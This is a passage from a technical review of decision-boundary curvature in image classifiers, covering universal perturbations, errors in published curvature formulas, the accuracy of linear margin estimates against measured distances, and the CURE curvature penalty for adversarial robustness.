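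Removing the curved directions from the input reduces a network's accuracy as well as its vulnerability. Jetley, Lord and Torr found such directions by averaging Hessians over boundary points, then tracked the class scores as an image moved along each one. Particular directions tended to be associated with particular classes, and the directions along which the networks were most vulnerable were also the ones they relied on for their accuracy.

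Shared curvature also helps to explain universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that change the class of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, give the geometric argument. Suppose an image is at distance r from the boundary and we move it perpendicular to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, we never reach it. If the boundary bends toward the image like a circle of radius R, we reach it after a distance of

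√(R² − (R − r)²) = √(2Rr − r²).

For r = 1 and R = 5 this is 3. A perturbation can therefore work on many images without pointing along the shortest path to the boundary for any of them, provided that the boundary near each image bends toward that image in the direction of the perturbation.

To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged LeNet's Hessians at boundary points near 100 training images. They drew random vectors from the span of the leading eigenvectors and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise changes the network's predictions for most images. These vectors changed its predictions for nearly 85% of validation images. An earlier algorithm achieves a similar rate but needs at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from a control subspace, built from the shortest paths to the boundary without using curvature, changed fewer predictions. This is good evidence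 that curvature itself matters, at least in a small network.

### Curvature in adversarial subspaces

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied larger networks and chose the directions separately for each image. Their search begins with the smallest perturbation δ₁ that changes the class. It then looks for the smallest such perturbation δ₂ perpendicular to δ₁, then for the smallest one perpendicular to both, and so on. At each step an optimizer minimizes

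1/L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and a binary search sets the weight λ. The perturbed image must be misclassified, have valid pixel values, and differ from the original in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier perturbations. The optimizer may miss the smallest perturbation, so the lengths it finds are upper bounds.

The team found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary was close to the image in many of them. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the published accuracies imply that a perturbation of length 0.25 changed the class of 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 1 changed the class of 60 images along the first direction and 19 along the tenth.

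The boundary might still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues searched for it along 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance to the boundary usually grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, although in some cases it was much greater between the axes than along them. They counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. In the ordinarily trained network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions reached such a point, so the slow growth describes only the directions in which a valid image reaches the boundary.

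For the curvature measurements, they replaced the ReLUs with exponential linear units, which have nonzero second derivatives for negative inputs, and retrained the networks. They then computed the shape operator, a linear map that takes a tangent direction v to the rate at which the boundary's unit normal turns as one moves along v, with a minus sign by convention. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors the principal directions.

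If the rows of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the shape operator s restricted to that subspace is PsPᵀ, which is a 10 × 10 matrix when the subspace has ten dimensions. Its eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures of the full boundary, so a badly chosen subspace can miss strong curvature, but no subspace can show stronger curvature than the boundary has.

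Random subspaces are badly chosen in this sense because the expected curvature along a random tangent direction is the average of all the principal curvatures. If 30 of the 3,071 principal curvatures on CIFAR-10 were 1 and the others were 0, the average would be about 0.01. So a boundary can look flat in random directions even if it is strongly curved in the directions an attacker would use.

On 50 images with ten directions each, the boundary was considerably more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training made it much flatter, especially in the adversarial subspaces, where there was more curvature to remove. The boundary was also flatter at points between two test images than at points near an adversarial example, and adversarial training flattened it in both places.

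Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects curvature far more than the architecture does. Repeating the experiment on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave a similar pattern, but this test used only ten images and eight directions per image. They trained each CIFAR-10 network once because five runs per method on handwritten digits had shown little variation. The digit networks were less curved overall than the CIFAR-10 networks, but within adversarial subspaces the adversarially trained digit network was more curved than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, so the amount of flattening appears to depend on the data as well.

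### The limit at the nearest point

All these studies measure curvature at or near the boundary point closest to an image, which limits what they can find. Let z be this point, r its distance from the image x, and n the unit vector from z toward x, so that x = z + rn. By definition, no boundary point lies inside the sphere of radius r around x. Along the curve z + tv + ½κt²n that defines the curvature κ in a tangent direction v, the squared distance from x is

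‖tv + (½κt² − r)n‖² = r² + (1 − κr)t² + higher-order terms.

If κ were greater than 1/r, points on this curve close to z would be nearer to x than z is, which is impossible. So κ is at most 1/r in every tangent direction. The boundary therefore cannot wrap around x more tightly than the sphere does, though it can bend away from x arbitrarily sharply.

A larger margin lowers this limit, which matters when comparing networks. Paiton and colleagues measured a median distance to the boundary of a little over 0.1 for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, so the limit on κ was nearly 10 at a typical image. For the adversarially trained version, the median was between 0.5 and 1, so the limit was between 1 and 2. Some of the strongest positive curvature may therefore have disappeared just because the boundary moved farther from the images. This can't explain the loss of negative curvature, which has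 no such limit.

A fairer comparison would use the product κr, which is at most 1 and does not depend on the units of the input. When κr is close to 1, the boundary stays at almost the same distance from x as one moves along it, and when κr is zero or negative, the distance grows quickly.

### Errors in the curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier papers computed boundary curvature with incorrect formulas. Their test case is F(x) = xᵀx, whose level set at radius r is a sphere with every principal curvature equal to 1/r, up to sign. They compare this known value with the eigenvalues of

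PHP / ‖∇F‖,

where H is the Hessian of F and P projects onto the tangent plane. Poole and colleagues used this formula. The average error was 0.5 for a circle of radius 1 and 5 for a circle of radius 0.1.

These errors come entirely from counting one eigenvalue too many. In n dimensions the matrix has n eigenvalues, but the sphere has only n − 1 principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction, which P maps to zero. Comparing that zero with 1/r gives an error of 1/r, or 1/(nr) when averaged over the n eigenvalues, which is exactly the error reported at every dimension and radius. The other eigenvalues are correct. Dropping the extra zero removes the error, though it would hardly matter for a boundary in 3,072 dimensions.

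A more serious problem is that Fawzi and colleagues omit a normalization. They print the projection as P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is correct only if ∇F has length 1. The curvatures along tangent directions are still right, because ∇Fᵀv = 0 for any tangent v. But the eigenvalue in the normal direction, which should be zero, is not. On the unit circle it is 9, for an average error of 4. The published comparison gives 24 for this case, which does not follow from the printed formula. With a steep gradient, the false eigenvalue could be mistaken for an extreme curvature or distort the average over all directions. Whether it affected any published result depends on whether the code normalized the gradient.

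Paiton and colleagues avoid the extra eigenvalue by treating the boundary as the graph of one coordinate, xₙ = g(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and differentiating implicitly. The correct second derivative is

∂ᵢⱼg = −(Fᵢⱼ + Fᵢₙ∂ⱼg + Fⱼₙ∂ᵢg + Fₙₙ∂ᵢg∂ⱼg) / Fₙ,

where the subscripts on F are partial derivatives. Their printed version has Fⱼₙ in place of Fᵢₙ in the second term. The sphere test cannot detect this, because both quantities are zero on a sphere. The slip is also harmless if one first rotates the axes so that the last one runs along the gradient, since the slopes ∂ᵢg and ∂ⱼg are then zero. In that case the method gives the same tangential curvatures as the projected Hessian.

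### Which way the boundary bends

The sign of the curvature is harder to establish than its size. In the results below, positive curvature means that the boundary bends toward the image.

The sign has no such meaning for the random networks of Poole and colleagues, since their surface has no data point on either side.

Fawzi and colleagues report that the decision boundary has mostly negative curvature near natural images, which most likely means that it bends away from them. But their paper is inconsistent about the sign. A table gives the average curvature as positive for 97% of the original images in LeNet and 94% in NiN. Their formula also has no minus sign, so if F is the correct class's score minus the rival's, a negative value means that the boundary bends toward the image. The best evidence for bending away is their method for detecting adversarial examples, which subtracts the image's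 own class score from the rival's and accepts the image as natural if the average curvature is negative. With the scores in that order, negative means that the boundary bends away. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the conference version by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the claim of negative curvature and adds that the sign is relative to the data point.

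The sign should flip for adversarial examples because a minimal adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the original image, next to almost the same piece of boundary. If that piece bends away from one image, it must bend toward the other. Fawzi and colleagues observed this flip for 96% of perturbed images in LeNet and 93% in NiN. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the detection method was more than 95% accurate for the network GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell when they made the perturbations two or five times longer, as one would expect if the perturbed image is no longer next to the same piece of boundary.

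The shape of the classification regions is consistent with this reading. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet network assigned to the same class and searched for a path between them that stayed inside the class's region. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds and always found a path that appeared to stay inside. But a random weighted average of five or more images from one region usually fell outside it, so the regions are not convex. A connected region whose boundary never bends away from the inside must be convex, so the boundaries of these regions must bend away somewhere, although not necessarily near natural images.

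Paiton and colleagues also find that ordinarily trained boundaries bend away from natural images on average, although every boundary point they examined had curvature of both signs. The sign they report depends on a stated convention, because flipping a graph's vertical axis reverses the sign of its curvature and their formula does not fix the axis's direction. If they applied the convention as stated, their finding agrees with that of Fawzi and colleagues. The limit on curvature at the nearest point may explain part of this agreement, since it caps only positive curvature.

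Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a shared subspace from the directions of largest positive curvature at LeNet's training images. The average curvature within this subspace was also positive at 1,000 validation images, as long as its dimension was small. These directions therefore remain positive on average at new images, but a few positive directions are compatible with a negative average over all 3,071.

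This result is harder to reconcile with the adversarial subspaces of Paiton and colleagues, where the average curvature was also negative for ordinarily trained networks. Both kinds of subspace contain directions in which small perturbations change the class, but the researchers chose the shared subspace for positive curvature across images and the adversarial subspaces for short distances from a single image. The networks and activation functions also differ. Measuring both kinds of subspace in the same network would show whether the results are compatible.

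### The loss around the image

Unlike boundary curvature, the Hessian of the loss includes the normal direction, though it also reflects the curvature of the loss function itself.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports all 3,072 eigenvalues of a ResNet-18's loss Hessian at 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples made the eigenvalues much smaller. This observation motivated CURE, a method that aims to make networks robust without using adversarial examples.

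Part of this drop could come from smaller gradients, since one term of the loss Hessian shrinks with the square of the gradient of the logit gap. Greater confidence would also shrink the Hessian, but is an unlikely cause here because adversarial training tends to make networks less confident. The eigenvalues alone don't show how much of the drop comes from a more linear logit gap.

The same paper also compared a one-step attack with a 20-step attack, which tests for curvature over the distances that matter to an attacker. The figures are robust accuracies:

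| Network | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original training | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| The same network after adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

If the loss were linear within the allowed radius, the single signed gradient step would be the best perturbation, and 19 further steps would not improve the attack. On the original network, they raise its success rate by 37.8 percentage points. For at least that share of the test images, an adversarial example existed within the radius but the single step did not find one. After fine-tuning, the difference is only 4.1 points.

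Curvature of the logit gaps is the natural explanation for most of the 37.8-point difference, but it may not be the only one. One signed step is optimal for two classes with a linear gap. With ten classes, the loss depends on nine gaps, and the step that initially raises it fastest may favor a class that is not the easiest to reach. A small difference between the two attacks is also weaker evidence of flatness than a large one is of curvature, because both attacks follow gradients, and gradient masking can make both fail on a surface that is far from flat.

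## How far linear estimates miss the true distance in trained networks

The curvature of trained networks gives reason to doubt the linear estimate, but only comparing it with measured distances can show how large its errors are. Researchers measure the distance by searching for a boundary point as close to the image as possible. The measured distance is an upper bound on the margin, so a linear estimate that exceeds it is too large. If the estimate is smaller, either it underestimates the margin or the search missed a closer point.

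Careful searches are slow. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) measured margins at 10,000 training images per network, solving a separate optimization problem for each of the nine rival classes. That came to 90,000 problems per network, and they needed 240 processor cores to process all their networks. The linear estimate needs only one gradient per rival class, which explains why people keep using it.

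### Underestimates in a network with smooth activations

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, then compared linear estimates with true distances. The network's inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which describe the image at several scales, and its activation was the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. It classified 84% of test images correctly.

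For each image, they minimized the ℓ2 distance to a point where the two class outputs are equal. An optimizer can get stuck on this problem, so they ran several. The optimizers almost always converged to the same point, and interior-point methods found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images.

The linear estimate was generally too short, by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. Failed searches probably don't explain the larger factor, because several different optimizers would all have had to miss boundary points 20 times closer than the ones they found.

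Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed the network's outputs with softmax, but they do not state whether they put those outputs or the logits into the formula. The choice affects the size of the estimate. With two classes and a logit gap F, the difference between the softmax outputs is tanh(F/2), and the linear estimate computed from it is

tanh(F/2) / (½·sech²(F/2)·‖∇F‖) = sinh(F) / ‖∇F‖.

The estimate from the logits is F/‖∇F‖. Using softmax outputs instead replaces F in the numerator with sinh(F), which is larger for any positive F. This makes the estimate longer, by 18% at F = 1 and by a factor of about 15 at F = 5, so softmax cannot explain why the estimates were too short. If the formula used softmax outputs, logits would have given even shorter estimates.

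The cause must then lie mostly in the logit gap itself. Let D be the distance to the nearest boundary point. Along the straight path to that point, the gap falls at an average rate of F/D, so the ratio of the linear estimate to the true distance equals this average rate divided by the gradient norm at the image. If the estimate is 20 times too short, the gap falls, on average, at a twentieth of the rate implied by the gradient at the image. The gap must therefore be steep at the image and much flatter over most of the path. This is surprising for S-shaped activations, because one would expect them to saturate far from the boundary and make the gradient at the image too small.

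The factor of 2 very close to the boundary is also odd, because the linear estimate should become exact as the image approaches the boundary, provided the gradient there is not zero. Either the gradient changes a lot within a distance of 0.01, or a constant factor entered the calculation. For example, dividing one softmax output's distance from 0.5 by the gradient of the difference between the two outputs would halve every estimate. But a constant factor cannot explain the growth from 2 to 20, so curvature probably accounts for much of the error at larger distances.

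Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also walked in the gradient direction until the class changed. The distance walked was on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point, so the gradient gave a usable direction but a very poor estimate of the distance. For 7% of the images, though, the walk left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary.

They still call the direction unreliable, because it often made a large angle with the direction to the closest boundary point, and the angle tended to grow with distance. The two findings are compatible because a moderate error in direction adds little distance. If the boundary is flat, moving at an angle θ to the shortest path multiplies the distance by 1/cos θ, which is 1.015 for 10 degrees and 1.06 for about 19 degrees.

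An attack with a fixed radius is a poor substitute for a distance measurement because maximizing the loss favours points well beyond the boundary. In one of their examples, maximizing the loss within a radius of 0.5 around an image produced an adversarial example at distance 0.494, although the closest boundary point they found was at 0.178. Compared with 0.494, an accurate linear estimate would have looked almost three times too short.

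### Overestimates in convolutional networks

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found errors in the other direction. The networks came from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a 2020 competition in which entrants had to rank trained networks by how well they would do on new data. The PGDL collection has 550 networks divided into eight tasks. Networks in the same task share a dataset and general architecture but differ in settings such as depth and width.

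Mouton compared linear estimates, computed from the logits, with distances measured by a modified version of DeepFool. The comparison used 500 training images for ten networks from Task 1, which classify CIFAR-10, and ten from Task 4, which classify CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. The modified DeepFool moves only a quarter of the way to the linearized boundary before computing a new gradient, can step back after crossing the boundary, and keeps pixel values within their allowed range. After 100 steps, the top two logits differed by at most 0.0001 at every point it returned.

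In tests on Task 1, this search found shorter distances than the kind of constrained optimizer Theunissen and colleagues used. It lost this advantage when it took full steps, as the original DeepFool does. Small steps probably help because the search can correct its direction before it has gone far.

The mean linear estimate exceeded the measured mean margin for all ten Task 1 networks. For Task 4 it was close to the measured mean, sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below. In the networks that Mouton examined image by image, the estimate was accurate where the measured margin was very small and became less reliable as the margin grew.

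Mouton argues that DeepFool should always be more accurate than the linear estimate, because it starts from the same approximation and then refines it. This is not guaranteed, since DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. But that error would make the measured distance too long and understate how much the linear estimate overestimates the true distance, so it would not undermine the finding for Task 1.

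Margins in Tasks 4 and 5 were about ten times smaller than in the other tasks, mainly because their networks take pixel values between 0 and 1 while the others take standardized values. Changing the input units does not affect the relative error, so this does not explain why the estimate was more accurate in Task 4 than in Task 1. That difference must come from something else, such as the data, the architecture or the batch normalization in Task 4, and comparing two tasks is not enough to separate these effects.

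Mouton also measured distances in the output space of the first convolutional layer. In that space, the linear estimate was sometimes far above or far below the true distance in Task 1, and consistently slightly below it in Task 4.

Like Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, Mouton found the smallest errors close to the boundary, but the errors farther away had opposite signs in the two studies, a conflict Mouton notes. The theory allows either sign, so it would be unwise to correct linear estimates by a standard factor or assume that they err on the safe side.

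### A favourable case near the boundary

The linear estimate did better in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), where Geiger, Jacot and colleagues needed the formula for a theory of how test error falls as networks grow. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each input had only ten numbers, the image's coordinates along the ten directions in which the digits vary most.

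Researchers averaged the outputs of networks trained from different random starting weights. They picked 200 test points that a single network and this average classified differently, so each point lay between the two decision boundaries. From each point, they followed the single network's gradient and compared where its output reached zero with where the linear estimate predicted it would.

The prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved for networks with about 13,600 and 6.4 million. (The caption gives the predicted distance as (f − f̄)/‖∇f‖, where f is the network's output and f̄ the average. That is an estimate of the distance between the two boundaries. A linear f would reach zero sooner, at f/‖∇f‖, which is presumably what the researchers plotted.)

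Geiger and colleagues checked only where the output reaches zero along the gradient, so a closer boundary point may exist in another direction. Still, this is the same crossing that the formula failed to predict for Yousefzadeh and O'Leary.

The most likely reason for the difference is that these points were close to the boundary. If a network and the average disagree on a point, the point lies between their boundaries, which nearly coincide when the networks are similar. An ordinary test image that the network classifies confidently would be a harder test of the linear estimate.

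Distance may also explain much of the improvement with size. According to the paper's theory, the differences between networks caused by their random starting weights shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. Going from 13,600 parameters to 6.4 million should therefore make the typical output at the selected points about 4.7 times smaller. Even if the gradient and curvature stayed the same, the number e = 2Mc/g², which controls the error of the linear estimate, would fall by the same factor, and the larger network's predictions would improve.

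Width may also help directly. Geiger and colleagues argue that the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network is smooth except at the training points. A very wide network would then have many slight creases instead of a few sharp ones, and its gradient would change more gradually. The lack of smoothness at training points could matter for Mouton's results, because Mouton measured distances from training images, and the gradient at a crease may be a poor guide to the slope around it. Comparing the errors at training and test images that are equally far from the boundary would test this conjecture.

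The number of input dimensions also differs, from 10 for Geiger and colleagues to 200 for Yousefzadeh and O'Leary and about 3,000 for Mouton. With only 10 dimensions, the output could curve toward zero in fewer directions. But the linear estimate worked well in Task 4 with about 3,000 dimensions and badly with 200, so high dimension alone does not make the estimate inaccurate.

Training is another possible explanation. Geiger and colleagues used a squared hinge loss, which is zero for a training point once its output reaches 1 on the correct side, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit gap grows. Scaling up the logits doesn't make the linear estimate less accurate. Continued training could also change the function's shape, but none of these experiments varied the loss while keeping everything else fixed.

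Distance from the boundary is the best-supported explanation for the errors, because Mouton saw them grow with distance within a single network, as did Yousefzadeh and O'Leary. No one distance is safe in all cases, because a linear estimate is reliable only until the gradient changes appreciably. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's figure of 0.01 is in units of their wavelet coefficients.

### Ranking networks with inaccurate distances

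The PGDL networks can also be used to test whether more accurate distances predict generalization better. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) ranked the networks in each task by mean margin and by test accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

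Mouton's thesis repeats the comparison with more careful measurements. These are its average correlations over the eight tasks, mostly from 5,000 training images per network:

| Where the margin is measured | Linear estimate | DeepFool, full steps | DeepFool, quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Input space, a few directions only | 0.58 | – | 0.66 |

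In the first two rows, measuring distance more accurately makes little difference to how well margins predict generalization. The quarter-step search finds the closest boundary points, yet it gives the lowest correlation in input space. The competition's score, which measures how much information the margin adds about generalization once the networks' settings are known, ranks the three input-space methods differently, at 4.1, 5.0 and 5.7 out of 100. All three are poor predictors by either measure. Mouton concludes that inaccurate distances are not the main reason margins fail to predict generalization, which seems right.

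The 2023 paper reported a larger disadvantage for DeepFool in input space, with a correlation of 0.09 against 0.24 for the linear estimate. But its search stopped when the average distance changed by less than 0.01 in one step, which is coarse for networks whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the thesis, Mouton tightened the threshold to 0.001 for the two tasks with such networks. Their correlations rose from 0.22 to 0.64 and from −0.04 to 0.44, which more than accounts for the higher average. The 2023 paper's DeepFool distances, which were meant to be more accurate than the linear estimates, were probably not very accurate in those two tasks.

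An estimate can be wrong at almost every image and still rank networks correctly. If every distance comes out three times too long, the order of the networks does not change. More generally, suppose that networks A and B have true mean margins m_A and m_B, with m_A the larger, and that the mean linear estimates are r_A·m_A and r_B·m_B. The estimate ranks them correctly as long as

r_A / r_B > m_B / m_A.

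With true means of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, the order reverses only if the estimate for B is inflated by more than 1.5 times as much as the estimate for A. Errors at individual images matter only through their effect on r_A and r_B, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the mean. The cancellation may be incomplete because images with large margins have the least reliable linear estimates and the most influence on the mean. Theunissen and colleagues found a long tail of such images in most of their margin distributions.

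The PGDL networks suit this kind of ranking because their estimates may well share a similar bias. Within a task, the networks have similar architectures, the same training data and about the same near-zero training loss. An ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one may not share a bias, because adversarial training changes the curvature. If the ordinary network has a true mean margin of 0.1 but its estimates are three times the true distance, its estimated mean will be 0.3, larger than the 0.25 of an adversarially trained network with accurate estimates.

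The correlations in the table also do not show that the linear estimate ranks the networks correctly by margin, because they compare each set of margins with test accuracy, not with the other set. A correlation of 0.24 means that a measure orders 62% of pairs the same way as test accuracy does. Two measures with this correlation could each misorder a different 38% of pairs, and so order as many as 76% differently from each other. Higher correlations give better evidence. In Task 2, they are 0.68 for the linear estimate and 0.66 for the quarter-step search, so the two must order at least 67% of pairs the same way.

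Accuracy does matter in the table's last row, where Mouton and colleagues searched for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. DeepFool gave a higher correlation than the linear estimate in six of the eight tasks, and in Task 8 it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.60. The boundary is usually much farther away in these directions, at least in the Task 4 networks, whose distances the paper plots. If linear estimates get worse with distance, they leave more error to correct here.

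### Linear distances after quantization

Linear distances remain in use. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) uses them to judge whether quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, shifts the decision boundary enough to matter. Let F be the gap between the top two logits before quantization and F_Q the gap between the same two logits afterwards. Kiselev takes |F|/‖∇F‖ as the distance to the boundary and |F_Q − F|/‖∇F‖ as the distance the boundary has moved. On three datasets of small images, the ratio of typical movement to typical distance correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the share of held-out decisions that changed.

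This is a useful warning signal, but it does not show that the distances are accurate. At a single image, the gradient norm cancels from the ratio and leaves |F_Q − F|/|F|, which does not involve a distance. Quantization can reverse the order of the two classes only if this ratio exceeds 1, however curved the network is. Kiselev's stopping rule divides one median by another, so the gradient norm does not cancel exactly over a whole dataset, but any error that multiplies all the distances by the same factor still cancels.

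The range of bit-widths also makes a high correlation easy to get. On handwritten digits, reducing the bit-width from 8 to 2 raised the median movement from 0.002 to 0.195 and the share of changed decisions from 0% to 11%. Almost any measure of how much quantization alters a network would rise along with that share.

Before quantization, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary was at least 0.18 for about nine in ten of the digits. The gradient norm does not cancel from this estimate, and Kiselev did not check the estimate by searching for boundary points.

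## Training penalties on curvature

Since curvature makes the linear margin estimate inaccurate, one remedy is to train networks whose logit gap curves less. Most researchers who have tried this wanted robustness to adversarial examples, not better distance estimates. A less curved gap makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the boundary can still be close if the gap falls steeply.

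### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that adversarial fine-tuning shrinks the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. To test whether this flattening causes robustness or only accompanies it, they designed CURE (curvature regularization), a penalty that flattens the loss without training the network to classify adversarial examples.

The derivation starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues λᵢ of the loss Hessian H at a training image. This sum equals the squared Frobenius norm of H, which is the sum of its squared entries. Computing all the entries would take far too long, but one can estimate the sum by multiplying H by random vectors. Let z have independent standard normal entries, and let uᵢ be the unit eigenvector that belongs to λᵢ. Then

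‖Hz‖² = Σ λᵢ²(uᵢᵀz)².

Each uᵢᵀz has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value of ‖Hz‖² is Σ λᵢ², as required. The product Hz needs no Hessian either, since two gradients approximate it:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h.

Averaging over many random vectors would still be slow, because each one needs another backward pass through the network. It would also be wasteful, because only a few eigenvalues are large and a random direction mostly misses them. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the signs of the loss gradient scaled to length 1:

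z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

Earlier work had found strong curvature along the gradient, and in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43. If one eigenvalue ν is much larger than the rest, a random unit vector z gives an expected ‖Hz‖² of about ν²/3072 on CIFAR-10, while a unit vector with a cosine of 0.43 to the top eigenvector gives at least 0.18ν², more than 500 times as much. The researchers chose the signed gradient because they were testing ℓ∞ perturbations, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results.

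The factor 1/h² only changes the weight of the penalty, so they dropped it. What remains is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute ∇ℓ(x) and take its signs to get z.
2. Compute the gradient again at x + hz.
3. Add γ times the squared difference to the ordinary loss, and update the weights to reduce the total.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took networks that already classified CIFAR-10 well and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then held it there. The weight γ was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for the larger WideResNet-28-10.

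A network could in principle reduce this penalty by moving its curvature into other directions. To check for this, they estimated the full Frobenius norm during training, using 100 random vectors at each of 1,000 images, and found that it fell along with the penalty. After training, the ResNet-18's eigenvalues also resembled those of the adversarially fine-tuned one.

The paper counts two backward passes for the penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. This understates the computation, because updating the weights also requires differentiating the gradients. When Srinivas and colleagues timed several methods, an epoch took about 100 seconds with ordinary training and about 500 with either CURE or adversarial training on a three-step attack. CURE therefore saves time only if it needs just a short fine-tuning run, or if the adversarial training it is compared with uses a much longer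 attack.

### What the step length controls

The step length h sets the distance over which CURE compares gradients. In a ReLU network, the penalty responds only to creases that lie between x and x + hz.

Since z has length 1 and 3,072 entries of equal size, a step of length h changes every pixel value by h/√3072. So x + hz is the point FGSM would produce with that radius. CURE trains the network to have nearly the same loss gradient at this point as at x, but not to classify the point correctly.

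The paper states that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, h = 1.5 changes each value by 0.027, about 1/300 of the attack radius of 8. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same h changes each value by 6.9/255, which is close to the attack radius of 8/255. The 0 to 1 scale fits the paper's argument for measuring gradient changes over larger distances, so the stated scale may be a mistake. Anyone reimplementing CURE has to determine which scale is correct, because the two produce very different penalties.

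### Results and later tests

These are the published CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
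| WideResNet, original images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE made an undefended network moderately robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12 to 14 points. In the abstract, the researchers call its robustness "on par with adversarial training", which is generous for gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. They suggest that the gaps may come from higher-order effects that CURE ignores or from poorly chosen values of γ and h. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% at a radius of 12/255, compared with a published figure of 33% for adversarial training.

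They also checked that PGD was not missing adversarial examples because of misleading gradients. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They then tried SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs instead of using its gradients. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have done better than PGD. It did slightly worse, leaving an accuracy of 44.5%, although it found stronger perturbations for a few images.

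Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, using CURE as a baseline for their own penalty, LLR. They attacked each image once per rival class, each time maximizing that class's logit minus the correct class's logit, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt changed the predicted class. The published CURE network was 37.57% accurate under this attack. Its accuracy on original images was 80.76%, which matches neither network in the CURE paper, so it is unclear whether 41.4% is the right published figure to compare with the 37.57%.

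Qin and colleagues also trained their own version of CURE, using softplus instead of ReLU. It reached 45.43%, compared with 48.79% for their adversarially trained network. They attribute most of their improvement over published results to a different learning-rate schedule, so CURE probably works better than its original results suggested. Their CURE network also lost less under stronger attacks, dropping 3.1 points from a 20-step attack to the strongest one, while their adversarially trained network dropped 8.0.

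*SOAR* (2020), which proposes another second-order penalty, reports failed attempts to reproduce CURE's results using both CURE's published code and a new implementation. Qin and colleagues reproduced and improved on those results, but their replication is not fully independent because Alhussein Fawzi co-authored both their paper and the CURE paper.

These scores are also old. Researchers now usually report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of different attacks with no settings to tune. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, report 54.79% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, also at 8/255. This is 18 points above CURE's figure for the same architecture, and the real difference is probably larger, because CURE's figure comes from 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test. The 2026 result is not a record,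 since ResNet-18 is a small network.

### Penalizing the loss also reduces the slope

CURE acts on the loss, not on the logit gap, and this makes its results harder to interpret. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, ∇ℓ = −σ(−F)∇F. If the gap F is exactly linear, ∇F is the same everywhere and the penalty becomes

(σ(−F(x + hz)) − σ(−F(x)))² · ‖∇F‖².

This isn't zero, even though the gap has no curvature at all. The network can reduce it by making the gap less steep.

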